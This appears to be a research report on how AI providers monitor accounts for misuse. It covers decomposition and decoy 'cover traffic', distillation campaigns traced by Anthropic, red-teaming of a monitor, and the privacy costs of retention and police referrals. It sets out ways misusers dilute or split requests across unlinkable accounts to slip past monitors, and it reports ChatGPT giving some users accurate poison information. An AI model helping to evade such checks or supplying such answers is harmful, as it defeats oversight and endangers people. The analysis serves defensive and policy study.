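In the tests, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini did both the scoring and the final reading, so any improvement had to come from giving the same model more to read. By contrast, in the systems that Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe, a stronger model does the second check.

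The groups also keep the monitor fast. With 100,000 earlier conversations in 1,000 groups, a new request needs 1,000 comparisons instead of 100,000. Regrouping all the conversations from scratch would require comparing about five billion pairs. Only a small share of requests go to the language model for the final step, and about 99% of requests had almost no extra delay.

### How many campaigns it caught

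The team tested the monitor on simulated campaigns in which AI agents worked on difficult computer security exercises through separate accounts. For the test, the monitor's rules prohibited these exercises but allowed ordinary programming and defensive security work. (The researchers do not argue that a real provider should ban such exercises.)

In an initial test at modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught nearly every task that an agent carried out step by step in one conversation, but only about 20% of tasks spread over separate accounts.

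In the main tests, the researchers mixed the campaigns with harmless conversations, mostly records of AI agents doing programming or using websites. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, which may be why the standard monitor did much better here than in the earlier test. They counted a harmless conversation as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it.

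| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Comparing accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Comparing accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, comparing accounts increased the detection rate for campaigns by about 11 percentage points at the same false-positive rate. With ten, the increase was 6 to 12 points, depending on the settings.

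Both monitors caught fewer campaigns in the larger test, probably mainly because their thresholds were stricter. The standard monitor scores each conversation separately, so extra traffic from other people cannot affect its scores. Its fall from 75% to 55% must come largely from the stricter threshold, which cut the false-positive rate from 2.72% to 1.47%. The researchers report that the other monitor's advantage narrows as the harmless traffic grows very large, though the figures in the table do not show this clearly.

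The new monitor caught more campaigns with a looser threshold. At 100 to one, it caught 85% with a false-positive rate of 4.3%, while the standard monitor needed a rate of 9% to catch as many. The new monitor also tended to act earlier. In one comparison, the longest-lasting campaigns (the 99th percentile) completed about 25 harmful steps before the first refusal, compared with 37 under the standard monitor. The researchers counted every step of campaigns that a monitor missed completely, so this measure also reflects how many campaigns each monitor caught.

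Even the lowest of these false-positive rates would mean refusing something in 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. The test may also have been easier than monitoring real traffic, because most of its harmless conversations were about ordinary programming and web tasks. Twenty students working on the same security exercise would form a group of similar, suspicious requests from different accounts, which the monitor does not distinguish from one person's requests sent through twenty accounts.

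### Other people's traffic is not cover

The harmless conversations in this test came from other users' records. The simulated attackers did not send them as decoys. The test therefore measured how well the monitor finds related requests among other users' conversations, which is similar to finding them among decoys but not the same.

Some of the results probably carry over to decoys. An unrelated decoy would join a different group, as a stranger's unrelated request does, and the rule that adds up the highest scores treats both the same way. But the researchers drew the background at random, so this test, like the Oxford one, does not show how a monitor would perform against deliberate decoys.

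In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (October 2026) tested what happens when misusers' own accounts also send ordinary requests. The misuse was distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train another model. AI companies usually forbid outsiders to do this to build a competitor. In the simulation, 50 accounts worked together, and each sent about as many requests as a typical user. The rest of the traffic came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The monitor had only the text of the requests, with no payment details or network addresses to connect the accounts.

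Khilar compared the accounts by topic. When the campaign sent only questions from a mathematics dataset, three detectors caught it in 86% to 100% of the weeks tested and raised false alarms in about 2% of weeks without a campaign. Monitors that judged one account at a time caught almost nothing. When ordinary prompts made up half of each account's requests, two of the three detectors caught nothing, but the third caught the campaign in 50% to 96% of weeks, depending on the setting.

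A simple version of the calculation shows why one detector still worked. Let *u* be the average topic profile of ordinary users, *c* the profile of the campaign's questions, and *h* the share of an account's requests that belong to the campaign. The account then differs from ordinary users by:

h × c + (1 − h) × u − u = h × (c − u)

Lowering *h* from 1 to 0.5 halves this difference but doesn't change its direction. A detector that looks for large differences can miss the padded accounts, but one that looks for accounts that all differ in the same direction can still catch them. The calculation is less exact for real accounts, because each one sends a limited number of requests and its topics vary by chance.

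Padding a campaign by replacing half of its useful questions with ordinary ones also reduced the copied model's improvement at mathematics, by 24% to 48% across the three campaign sizes Khilar tested.

These results depend heavily on the campaign's share of the traffic. Colluding accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts in the main tests. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low. Fifty colluding accounts among 100,000 would be only 0.05%.

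Ordinary users also resemble each other, sometimes very closely, as when a class asks about the same homework or a company sends the same template from several accounts. A campaign is noticeable only if it stands out more than the most distinctive of these harmless groups. In one of Khilar's experiments, harmless teams that ran a standard mathematics test through three or ten accounts set off a detector in about 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did. The detector had found accounts that shared an unusual topic, which was not enough to tell what the answers were for.

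### Two months of attacks

The team behind the May 2026 monitor also asked six people to try to defeat it (red-teaming). Over two months they made more than 100,000 attempts, in 2,985 sessions and under 1,159 user IDs. They had much more information than a real attacker would, because a dashboard showed them the suspicion scores and the group the monitor had assigned each request to.

The red-teamers found weaknesses, and the researchers changed the monitor to address them. Because the red-teamers attacked a series of versions, the results do not show how well the final one would withstand a new red team. The researchers report totals for two of the four kinds of attack. The monitor caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) of one kind and all 29 sessions of the other. For attacks spread over several accounts, which the monitor was designed to catch, the researchers chart how the catch rate changed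 as evidence built up but give no total.

Surprisingly, the monitor also helped against jailbreaks, which it was not designed for. People rarely get past a model's refusal on the first attempt, so they try many versions of the same prompt. The red-teamers often reused versions of an attack under new user IDs, and the monitor grouped these versions together. The more related activity it had from other sessions, the more often it flagged the next attempt. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off.

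Repeated attempts can therefore expose a misuser, since each failure may leave evidence that helps the monitor recognise the next attempt. Sending decoys between attempts would not delete that evidence. But the researchers conclude that their monitor does not solve the problem, and that someone who puts enough effort into disguising a task can still complete part of it.

### When the accounts cannot be linked

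Comparing requests works only if the requests have something recognisable in common. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that when a harmful task is split into harmless-looking requests from accounts the provider cannot link, the provider cannot keep both missed attacks and false blocks low using request history alone. A misuser and a student may send the same request and differ only in the other answers they collect, which the provider can see only if it knows which accounts belong to each of them.

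This is why linking accounts matters more than the number of decoys. Suppose the provider discovers that the six accounts in the example belong to one person. Their twelve flags then go into a single record, putting it at four times the limit for a review. Sending 1,000 ordinary requests as well would not remove any of those flags. If the provider never connects the accounts, each one stays at two flags, below the limit, even if the person sends no decoys.

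A provider can change a rule that dilution defeats, for example by counting flags instead of calculating their share. Missing linkage is harder to fix, because no way of adding up an account's requests can include evidence from an account that the provider does not know is connected. (Neither problem matters much for requests that plainly break the rules.)

Knowing only some of a campaign's accounts can help a monitor find the rest. When Khilar gave the monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts, it recovered 96% to 100% of the full set by looking for others with the same pattern of topics. This is a best case, because the test assumed that the provider knew how many accounts to look for and had ideal thresholds.

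The timing of requests can also be evidence that accounts are linked, whatever their users ask. In a later paper, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), Khilar used only the times at which requests arrived and answers finished. When one program shares its work among many accounts, their activity can follow a pattern that independent users would be unlikely to produce. Khilar placed simulated groups of such accounts among 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts from a public AI service and revealed a fifth of each group to a detector. For four of the kinds of group tested, the detector used 20 minutes of traffic to rank the remaining members above unrelated accounts with an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00. It did less well on some other kinds, and some arrangements leave no usable pattern.

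The content of a decoy does not affect this timing signal. But timing shows only that accounts share the same software. One of the four kinds of group represented a legitimate company that split its work among several accounts, and the detector found it as easily as the others. In the real traffic, Khilar found 46 accounts that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour, almost certainly because one program was distributing the work. There was no way to tell who ran them or whether they were doing anything wrong.

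A mistaken link can also hurt innocent people. If a provider merges the histories of two strangers because they share a university network, their combined requests may look like parts of one harmful project. Providers can reduce this risk by requiring several kinds of evidence or by asking for more before they act. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes using metadata to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation instead of banning them one by one, and requiring some users to verify their identity to keep access.

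## Have real misuse campaigns used cover traffic, and how were they caught?

Several real campaigns have hidden among other people's requests, but apparently no public case exists of someone inventing decoys to hide misuse from an AI provider. In the clearest example, Anthropic in February 2026 accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. That is an average of almost 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach.

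Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic describes the mixing as a way to make detection harder, but a reseller's traffic would combine different customers' requests anyway, so some of the mixing may not have been meant to avoid detection.

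The other customers wanted answers to their queries, so those queries were not decoys in the strict sense. The methods that researchers used against TrackMeNot look for queries that a person would be unlikely to send, so they might not have flagged these. Anthropic has not published what share of the network's traffic was copying, or which of the three companies used it.

### How Anthropic traced the accounts

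Anthropic found that the copying requests themselves were distinctive, because versions of the same prompt could arrive tens of thousands of times. It then used other evidence to identify who was responsible.

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | coordinated timing, shared payment methods, and technical records that led to specific researchers |
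| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | technical records that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | technical records, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

In some cases, other companies had also seen the same people on their own services.

Cover traffic could weaken the evidence from the requests themselves, as padding did for two of Khilar's three detectors. But Khilar's monitor used only the text. Unrelated requests do not change who paid for an account or remove a link that the provider has already found between two accounts.

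It is less clear whether the cover traffic delayed detection. Anthropic used most of the evidence in the table to identify the company behind a campaign, and it does not explain what first made it suspicious. It acknowledges that Moonshot's mix of account types made the campaign harder to recognise as coordinated. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

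Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it used the same announcement to argue for limits on chip exports to China. After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, American officials accused the company of copying US models too. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the accusation. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected it and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

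### Later cases with cover

Banning the accounts did not end the copying. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, more than nine times the total for the three companies in February. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the copiers' traffic was mixed together as well.

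Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a letter in June. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment from the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, when Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, covered the dispute. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. (Anthropic's September report also accuses SenseTime.)

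Some ordinary requests were part of the copying rather than cover for it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, showed them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. A monitor would have had difficulty separating the copying from ordinary use, because the same requests served both purposes. The forwarding also sent Anthropic private information from customers who thought they were using Kimi.

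In another case, a lone hacktivist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist used stolen API keys, the codes that let software send requests on a customer's account, so the hacking requests were mixed with the real owners' requests. This provided cover without the hacktivist having to add harmless requests. Anthropic lists such cover as one of three benefits of stolen keys, along with their resale value and free computing. It does not explain how it noticed the activity or told the hacktivist's requests apart from the owners'.

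A third case was a reseller account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer, a scientist, used it to draft a grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Anthropic's classifiers did not block the work because the proposal was about weakening a virus, and that knowledge could serve medicine or a weapon. The other customers' traffic was not the reason. Anthropic does not claim that the scientist intended harm. It traced the reseller's logins to equipment shared with a group of accounts it had already banned, so the evidence again came from the account rather than the requests.

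Misusers also do ordinary work, which can dilute their misuse even if they aren't trying to hide it. In two of the influence operations in the September report, an advertising or marketing firm ran the campaign alongside its normal business. A Kenyan operator used the same process to write fake grassroots political posts and advertisements for shops. Real accounts may therefore often look like the mixed histories in Brown and colleagues' simulation, even if nobody is sending decoys.

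### Tasks that looked harmless

Other campaigns relied on decomposition or a false explanation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that had Claude carry out much of its hacking in small technical tasks that looked routine. The group also claimed to be doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 because the activity went on for so long, but the pretence had worked long enough for the attacks to begin.

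The group had no need of unrelated requests to draw attention away from the harmful ones, because it had made the harmful ones look like ordinary work. Several cases in Anthropic's September report are similar:

- An Iranian developer of surveillance malware divided the work into web development requests that each looked harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work across smaller sessions.
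- A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons spread its work over many sessions, so that no single one revealed the purpose. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all of them. Anthropic found the group through an internal investigation into suspected weapons work.
- A Russian buyer of military and civilian goods asked for price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches. Anthropic notes that such activity is especially hard to identify because each request seems mundane.

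These cases are consistent with the laboratory results, in which classifiers made more mistakes on requests split into parts than on whole ones. They also suggest that a skilled misuser may have little reason to send decoys.

### Reports from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025). *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026) lists cases from OpenAI's February 2026 report, including a dating scam, people posing as lawyers, and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. It does not describe cover traffic in any of the cases it lists.

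In OpenAI's later cases, users mostly disguised who they were. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location, and produced comments and cartoons criticising US technology policy. The accounts also edited work reports, another case of ordinary work alongside misuse. In August, OpenAI banned accounts it linked to a pro-Russia operation. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the operation included a think tank that used real researchers' names.

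Google (2026) has seen frequent attempts by private companies around the world to copy its models, and has disabled accounts associated with them. Distillation therefore affects more than one provider, but the clear public examples of cover traffic still come from Anthropic. This difference may reflect how much detail each company publishes as much as what happens on its service.

### Answers first, bans later

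A monitor can identify a misuser correctly but too late. In July 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, as recounted in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). Most of the questions were about poisons. ChatGPT answered some of them in terms a high school student could follow, and experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. The company told the *Journal* that it refers such cases to the police when it considers the danger credible, and that its models are designed to refuse harmful requests.

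The *Journal* did not fully explain how OpenAI found these conversations, and nothing in Pearl's account suggests that the users sent decoys. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that executives reportedly told staff the models should not refuse too often, because this would block health researchers. Some of the failure may therefore have come from a decision to limit refusals rather than from difficulty recognising the requests.

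A late ban helps more against some kinds of misuse than others. Copying a model takes a huge number of answers, so stopping the campaign halfway prevents much of the harm. But someone who wants a recipe for a poison may need only one good answer, so even if account-level detection identified every decoy in that person's history, it could be too late to prevent much harm. Checks that can block an answer before the user reads it therefore matter most for such requests.

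### The campaigns nobody caught

Public cases are a skewed sample because providers can report only the campaigns they found. Anthropic's study of cyber misuse drew on 832 accounts the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It shows how those users behaved but includes nobody who escaped notice. The September report is even more selective, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical.

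The small number of known campaigns with cover traffic therefore has two very different explanations, as these invented figures show.

| | Cover is rare and does not work | Cover is common and works |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns that use cover | 20 | 200 |
| Share that the provider catches | 50% | 5% |
| Campaigns caught | 10 | 10 |
| Campaigns missed | 10 | 190 |

Ten successful investigations would prove that cover traffic can fail, but not that it usually does, because the provider would publish the same ten cases even if many other campaigns had gone undetected.

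Outside tips reveal some of the misuse that a provider's own systems had not yet found. Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in its September report this way. A group that investigates Russian influence abroad alerted it to one in the Central African Republic, and information from OpenAI led it to the Kenyan operator. Two in nine is not an estimate of the share Anthropic misses, because it might have found both later without help, and outsiders can only report operations they have noticed.

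Chance can also play a part in detection. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. The investigation uncovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Requests like this one would normally have gone through the platform, which used a service with zero data retention to hide their content. Anthropic apparently discovered the platform because this request took a different route. It banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

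A provider could measure what it misses more directly by having experts review randomly chosen accounts, including ones that no monitor had flagged. Anthropic did something a little like this when it examined 30 days of activity that it associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But the search covered only users whom Anthropic had already connected to those institutions, and it did not produce an estimate of how much misuse the company's monitors miss.

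## What does monitoring that withstands decoys cost ordinary users?

Monitoring that withstands decoys requires more information about customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong, than checking requests one at a time. To judge an account by its history, the provider has to store that history, and comparing accounts works better if the provider knows which ones belong together. People have to read the doubtful cases, and a ban achieves little if the banned user can open a new account without showing who they are.

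### How long providers keep conversations

Providers often keep flagged conversations much longer than ordinary ones. The retention periods for Claude below come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and, for businesses, its *How long do you store my organization's data?*. The third row comes from OpenAI's published data rules for its API.

| Service | Ordinary conversations | Exceptions |
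|---|---|---|
| Claude, personal plans | up to 30 days after the user deletes them | flagged content up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 years |
| Claude API | up to 30 days | the same for flagged content |
| OpenAI API | up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | longer if the law requires it or OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to prevent harm |

At Anthropic, an automated flag is enough to trigger longer retention, so a false alarm can keep an innocent conversation on file for two years and its score for seven. Google keeps human-reviewed Gemini chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them, according to IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*.

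Decoys alone give a provider little reason to keep a user's whole history. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built stores only the 30 most suspicious requests, so it could discard the rest, including most decoys. Decomposition gives a provider a better reason to keep whole histories, because a harmless-looking request may become suspicious only when another one arrives weeks later. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios and other reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect.

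Since 9 June 2026, business customers with zero data retention have had to accept 30 days of storage to use Anthropic's most capable models. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who rewords the same prompt hundreds of times, hoping to get one past the safeguards. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in some cases, such as after an automated flag. Each visit goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and wrote that it could pose "real risks to our business success", which suggests that the company considers the records valuable.

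OpenAI's API rules now list its automated alternative, Private Safety Processing, as an option for customers who set up storage they control. But the rules also let OpenAI withdraw zero data retention for a particular customer and model after written notice. It may then keep the customer's content in encrypted logs that its staff read only if the law requires it. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. It also keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review, whatever the customer's settings.

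People who use ChatGPT on a free or personal paid plan cannot get zero data retention. Anthropic's personal plans don't offer it either, and the company was already storing those conversations before June. Individuals therefore have less protection from their provider than many businesses do, although they are the most likely to ask about an illness or a marriage.

### Names attached to accounts

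A provider can compare accounts or keep banned users out more easily if it knows who its users are. Pham, Sheffey and colleagues (*ProxyGPT*, 2024, updated 2025) checked ten popular chatbots. In May 2025, Claude, DeepSeek and Poe always required users to log in, and the other seven required it for full access. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok allowed some use without an account, but not through the Tor anonymity network.

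An email address or phone number is weak evidence of identity, so keeping out disposable accounts may require stronger checks. Anthropic has already required identity verification from some users it suspected of misuse. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), adults whom OpenAI's age-prediction system mistakes for under-18s can correct the error through Persona, an outside verification company. That check concerns age, not misuse, but it also asks an innocent person for more information because an automated system made a mistake.

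In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, a legal study of how users lose control of their chatbot conversations, Christakis (2026) points out that court orders, lawsuits and data breaches can expose stored conversations. In December 2025, a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give its opponents in a copyright case 20 million ChatGPT conversations, mostly from people who had nothing to do with the case.

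Governments ask for much less, but their requests are increasing. The 2025 figures come from an OpenAI report, and the 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

| Government requests to OpenAI | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| For information other than conversations | 224 | 620 |
| For the content of conversations | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency requests | 10 | 28 |

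In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts, a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users. But a single request can be very broad. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, describes "reverse" warrants that require a company to search its records for everyone who typed a certain phrase. Christakis expects the same to happen with prompts. An honest person whose decoys included the phrase would be identified too.

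EFF predicts that without strong privacy protections people will stop asking chatbots about subjects such as abortion pills, protests or how to leave an abusive partner, but it does not measure how many have stopped. It wants police to need a warrant for chat logs. It also wants companies to store less data, fight bulk demands in court, warn users before handing over their data and publish the number of demands they receive. Of these proposals, only storing less data conflicts directly with account-level detection. A provider could keep 30 days of history to look for misuse and still contest every bulk warrant.

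### Reviewers and the police

Automated systems flag conversations that people must then read, which many users do not expect. In October 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman who had allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that Anthropic's software flagged her chats, an employee read them, and the company judged the threat credible and told the local police. According to the sheriff, she said she had used Claude like a diary. Of the five large chatbots in the study that IAPP describes, only Gemini prominently warned users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see.

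OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Its criteria do not require a user to name a target, a method and a time. The company did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges, which countries received them, or how the total compares with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to publishing error rates. Anthropic made two referrals within six weeks in autumn 2026 and has published no threshold for them (Brinsa, 2026, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*).

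Without error rates, outsiders have only individual cases, and these point in different directions:

- In Canada, a person who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026 had relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan it. Wilkins reports that OpenAI's systems had flagged the conversations for human review months earlier, and that staff knew about them.
- In Florida, OpenAI reported a man who had repeatedly described plans to murder his former girlfriend, and police arrested him. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, concludes that the report plausibly prevented harm.
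- In Brazil, police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans over two months to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies.
- In Strasbourg, a tactical police unit arrested a man who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. As Particle News' *FBI flag of ChatGPT threat leads to RAID arrest in Strasbourg* recounts, police found no weapon and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems, and after his release from custody he went into hospital involuntarily.

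The Canadian case is the best argument for monitoring but also shows its limits, since detection did not lead to a report in time. The Brazilian and Florida suspects allegedly returned to their plans repeatedly, a pattern that an account's history can reveal. The Strasbourg case is harder to classify because the man committed no crime that prosecutors would pursue but may have needed help. A provider that lowers its reporting threshold will miss fewer people like the Canadian attacker but send the police to more people like the man in Strasbourg.

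Critics also worry that reporting will expand. When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it sometimes alerts the police, some people quoted by Futurism pointed out that technology companies have often widened surveillance under pressure from governments and the public. Fear of lawsuits may add to that pressure by giving companies a reason to report doubtful cases. Jennifer Granick, a surveillance lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, expects more lawsuits over when a company has a duty to report a user, according to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026).

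### When an honest person sends decoys

Someone who sends decoys for privacy still sends the provider every real request. The provider stores the real requests for as long as it would without decoys, its staff can read them in the same circumstances, and a court can order it to hand them over. Decoys may, however, make personalised advertising less accurate. OpenAI began testing advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026 for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest plans, with personalisation on by default.

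The decoys can also cause false alarms. Suppose a person makes 200 real requests a month and adds nine decoys on everyday subjects to each. The table is based on the invented rate used earlier, one false flag per 1,000 ordinary requests, and again on the assumption that flags are independent.

| | 200 real requests | 200 real requests and 1,800 decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of false flags | 0.2 | 2 |
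| Chance of three or more | about 0.1% | about 32% |
| Average share of requests flagged | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A provider that reviews every account with three or more flags would review this person in about one month out of three. A provider that looks at the share of flagged requests would see no difference, but dilution can defeat that rule. A rule that withstands a misuser's decoys therefore makes decoys riskier for an honest person.

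Decoys on sensitive subjects, such as "letterbomb" in TrackMeNot's word list, carry a greater risk because a classifier may flag them correctly. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that when a person's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT would become more cautious about giving information that could be misused. It would also end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and might pause the account if this happened repeatedly. Decoys about weapons or attacks could therefore make ChatGPT's answers to a user's real questions less useful. In the worst case, a reviewer might mistake a decoy for a threat.

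The evidence above does not show how often honest people who send decoys get into trouble. Their extra risk is inferred from how monitors work. The tests of ConfusionPrompt, SharedRequest and PromptPET used simulated profilers, not misuse monitors, so they do not show whether these people are flagged more often.

Software that sends decoys automatically may also break the terms of a service that forbids automated use of personal accounts. People who break or circumvent OpenAI's rules and safeguards may lose access under its *Usage policies* (2026). The provider may not be able to tell a person who only wants to confuse advertisers from one who is trying to get past a safeguard.

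If OpenAI restricts an account by mistake, the user can appeal by email or through its support service. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company may reassess the case with any new information the user provides, and it reverses the action if the appeal succeeds. A successful appeal cannot undo an arrest, however. A user who sent decoys would have an obvious reason to identify them in an appeal, but doing so would tell the provider which requests were real. Business customers face a similar choice under Private Safety Processing, where they can voluntarily share their content with OpenAI to support an appeal.

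### Other ways to protect privacy

Decoys are unusual among privacy measures because the provider still receives everything it would have received without them. Other measures hide something from the provider, and how much they weaken monitoring depends on what they hide.

| Measure | What the provider can no longer see | What misuse monitoring loses |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys | nothing | little if the provider counts flags, more if it looks at their share |
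| Sending less | whatever the person leaves out | some context |
| Redaction | names, places and other details | clues about identity and purpose |
| Anonymous access | who sent each request | the person's history, and much of the effect of a ban |
| Protected hardware | the text of the conversation | every check that reads text outside the hardware |
| A model on the user's own computer | everything | everything |

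Sending a provider less information weakens its monitoring very little, because the provider gives no help with a question it never receives. But people find it hard to share less. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a month. Most were reluctant to share sensitive information, but many struggled to balance privacy against getting a useful answer. Few took other precautions, and only 7% had opted out of having their chats used for training. Some wrongly believed that opting out or deleting a chat would make a model forget what it had already learned.

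Redaction usually leaves the request itself intact, so a per-request classifier can still detect a request for malware after the user removes their name and employer. Redaction may cause problems when the rules depend on the user's purpose. A security consultant who removes the client's name and contract details also removes the evidence that the work is legitimate, and may look more like a criminal.

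With anonymous access, the provider can read every request and block harmful answers, but it cannot build up a history of the person who sent them. Pham and colleagues' system, ProxyGPT, passes requests to volunteers, who submit them through their own accounts. It adds less than ten seconds to an average answer. The researchers measure anonymity by how evenly the provider's suspicion falls on the possible senders:

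degree of anonymity = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ) / log₂ n

Here n is the number of possible senders and each p is the probability that a given sender made the request. If 1,000 people are equally likely, the result is 1. If a clue in the request makes one of them 90% likely and the others share the remaining 10% equally, the result falls to about 0.15. The paper's text reverses the two ends of the scale. ProxyGPT does not remove such clues, so a person who mentions a rare job in a small town may not be anonymous at all.

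ProxyGPT also moves some of the responsibility for preventing misuse from the provider to the volunteers. They can choose to run a small version of Llama Guard, with about a billion parameters, in their browsers to reject harmful requests. This filter would not have access to requests the same user had sent through other volunteers. If it misses a harmful request, that request goes on the volunteer's record, so a volunteer could lose an account because of what a stranger asked.

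Protected hardware, as used in confidential prompting, can hide the text from the provider altogether. Encryption could do so without special hardware, but Pham and colleagues cite a system that needed eight minutes to produce one token from an eight-token prompt. The hardware approach is already in wide use. On 13 May 2026, Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that processes conversations with its AI inside hardware Meta cannot see into. Christakis welcomes this because a provider cannot easily refer, disclose or leak a conversation it cannot read, but notes that the provider also cannot step in to prevent harm.

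A model that runs on the user's own computer gives the most privacy, but the provider has nothing to monitor and cannot compare requests, block answers or close accounts. The user also gives up some quality, at least when the local model is weaker, as it was in the 2024 tests of ConfusionPrompt.

A provider using protected hardware could still monitor for misuse by running automated checks inside it and releasing only a warning, much as Private Safety Processing gives OpenAI only the type and severity of a problem. This would preserve some account-level detection without exposing everyone's conversations to staff. But reviewers now dismiss false alarms by reading the surrounding conversation, which they could not do with only a warning. An honest user who was flagged by mistake would have to accept the automated result or show the company the conversation.
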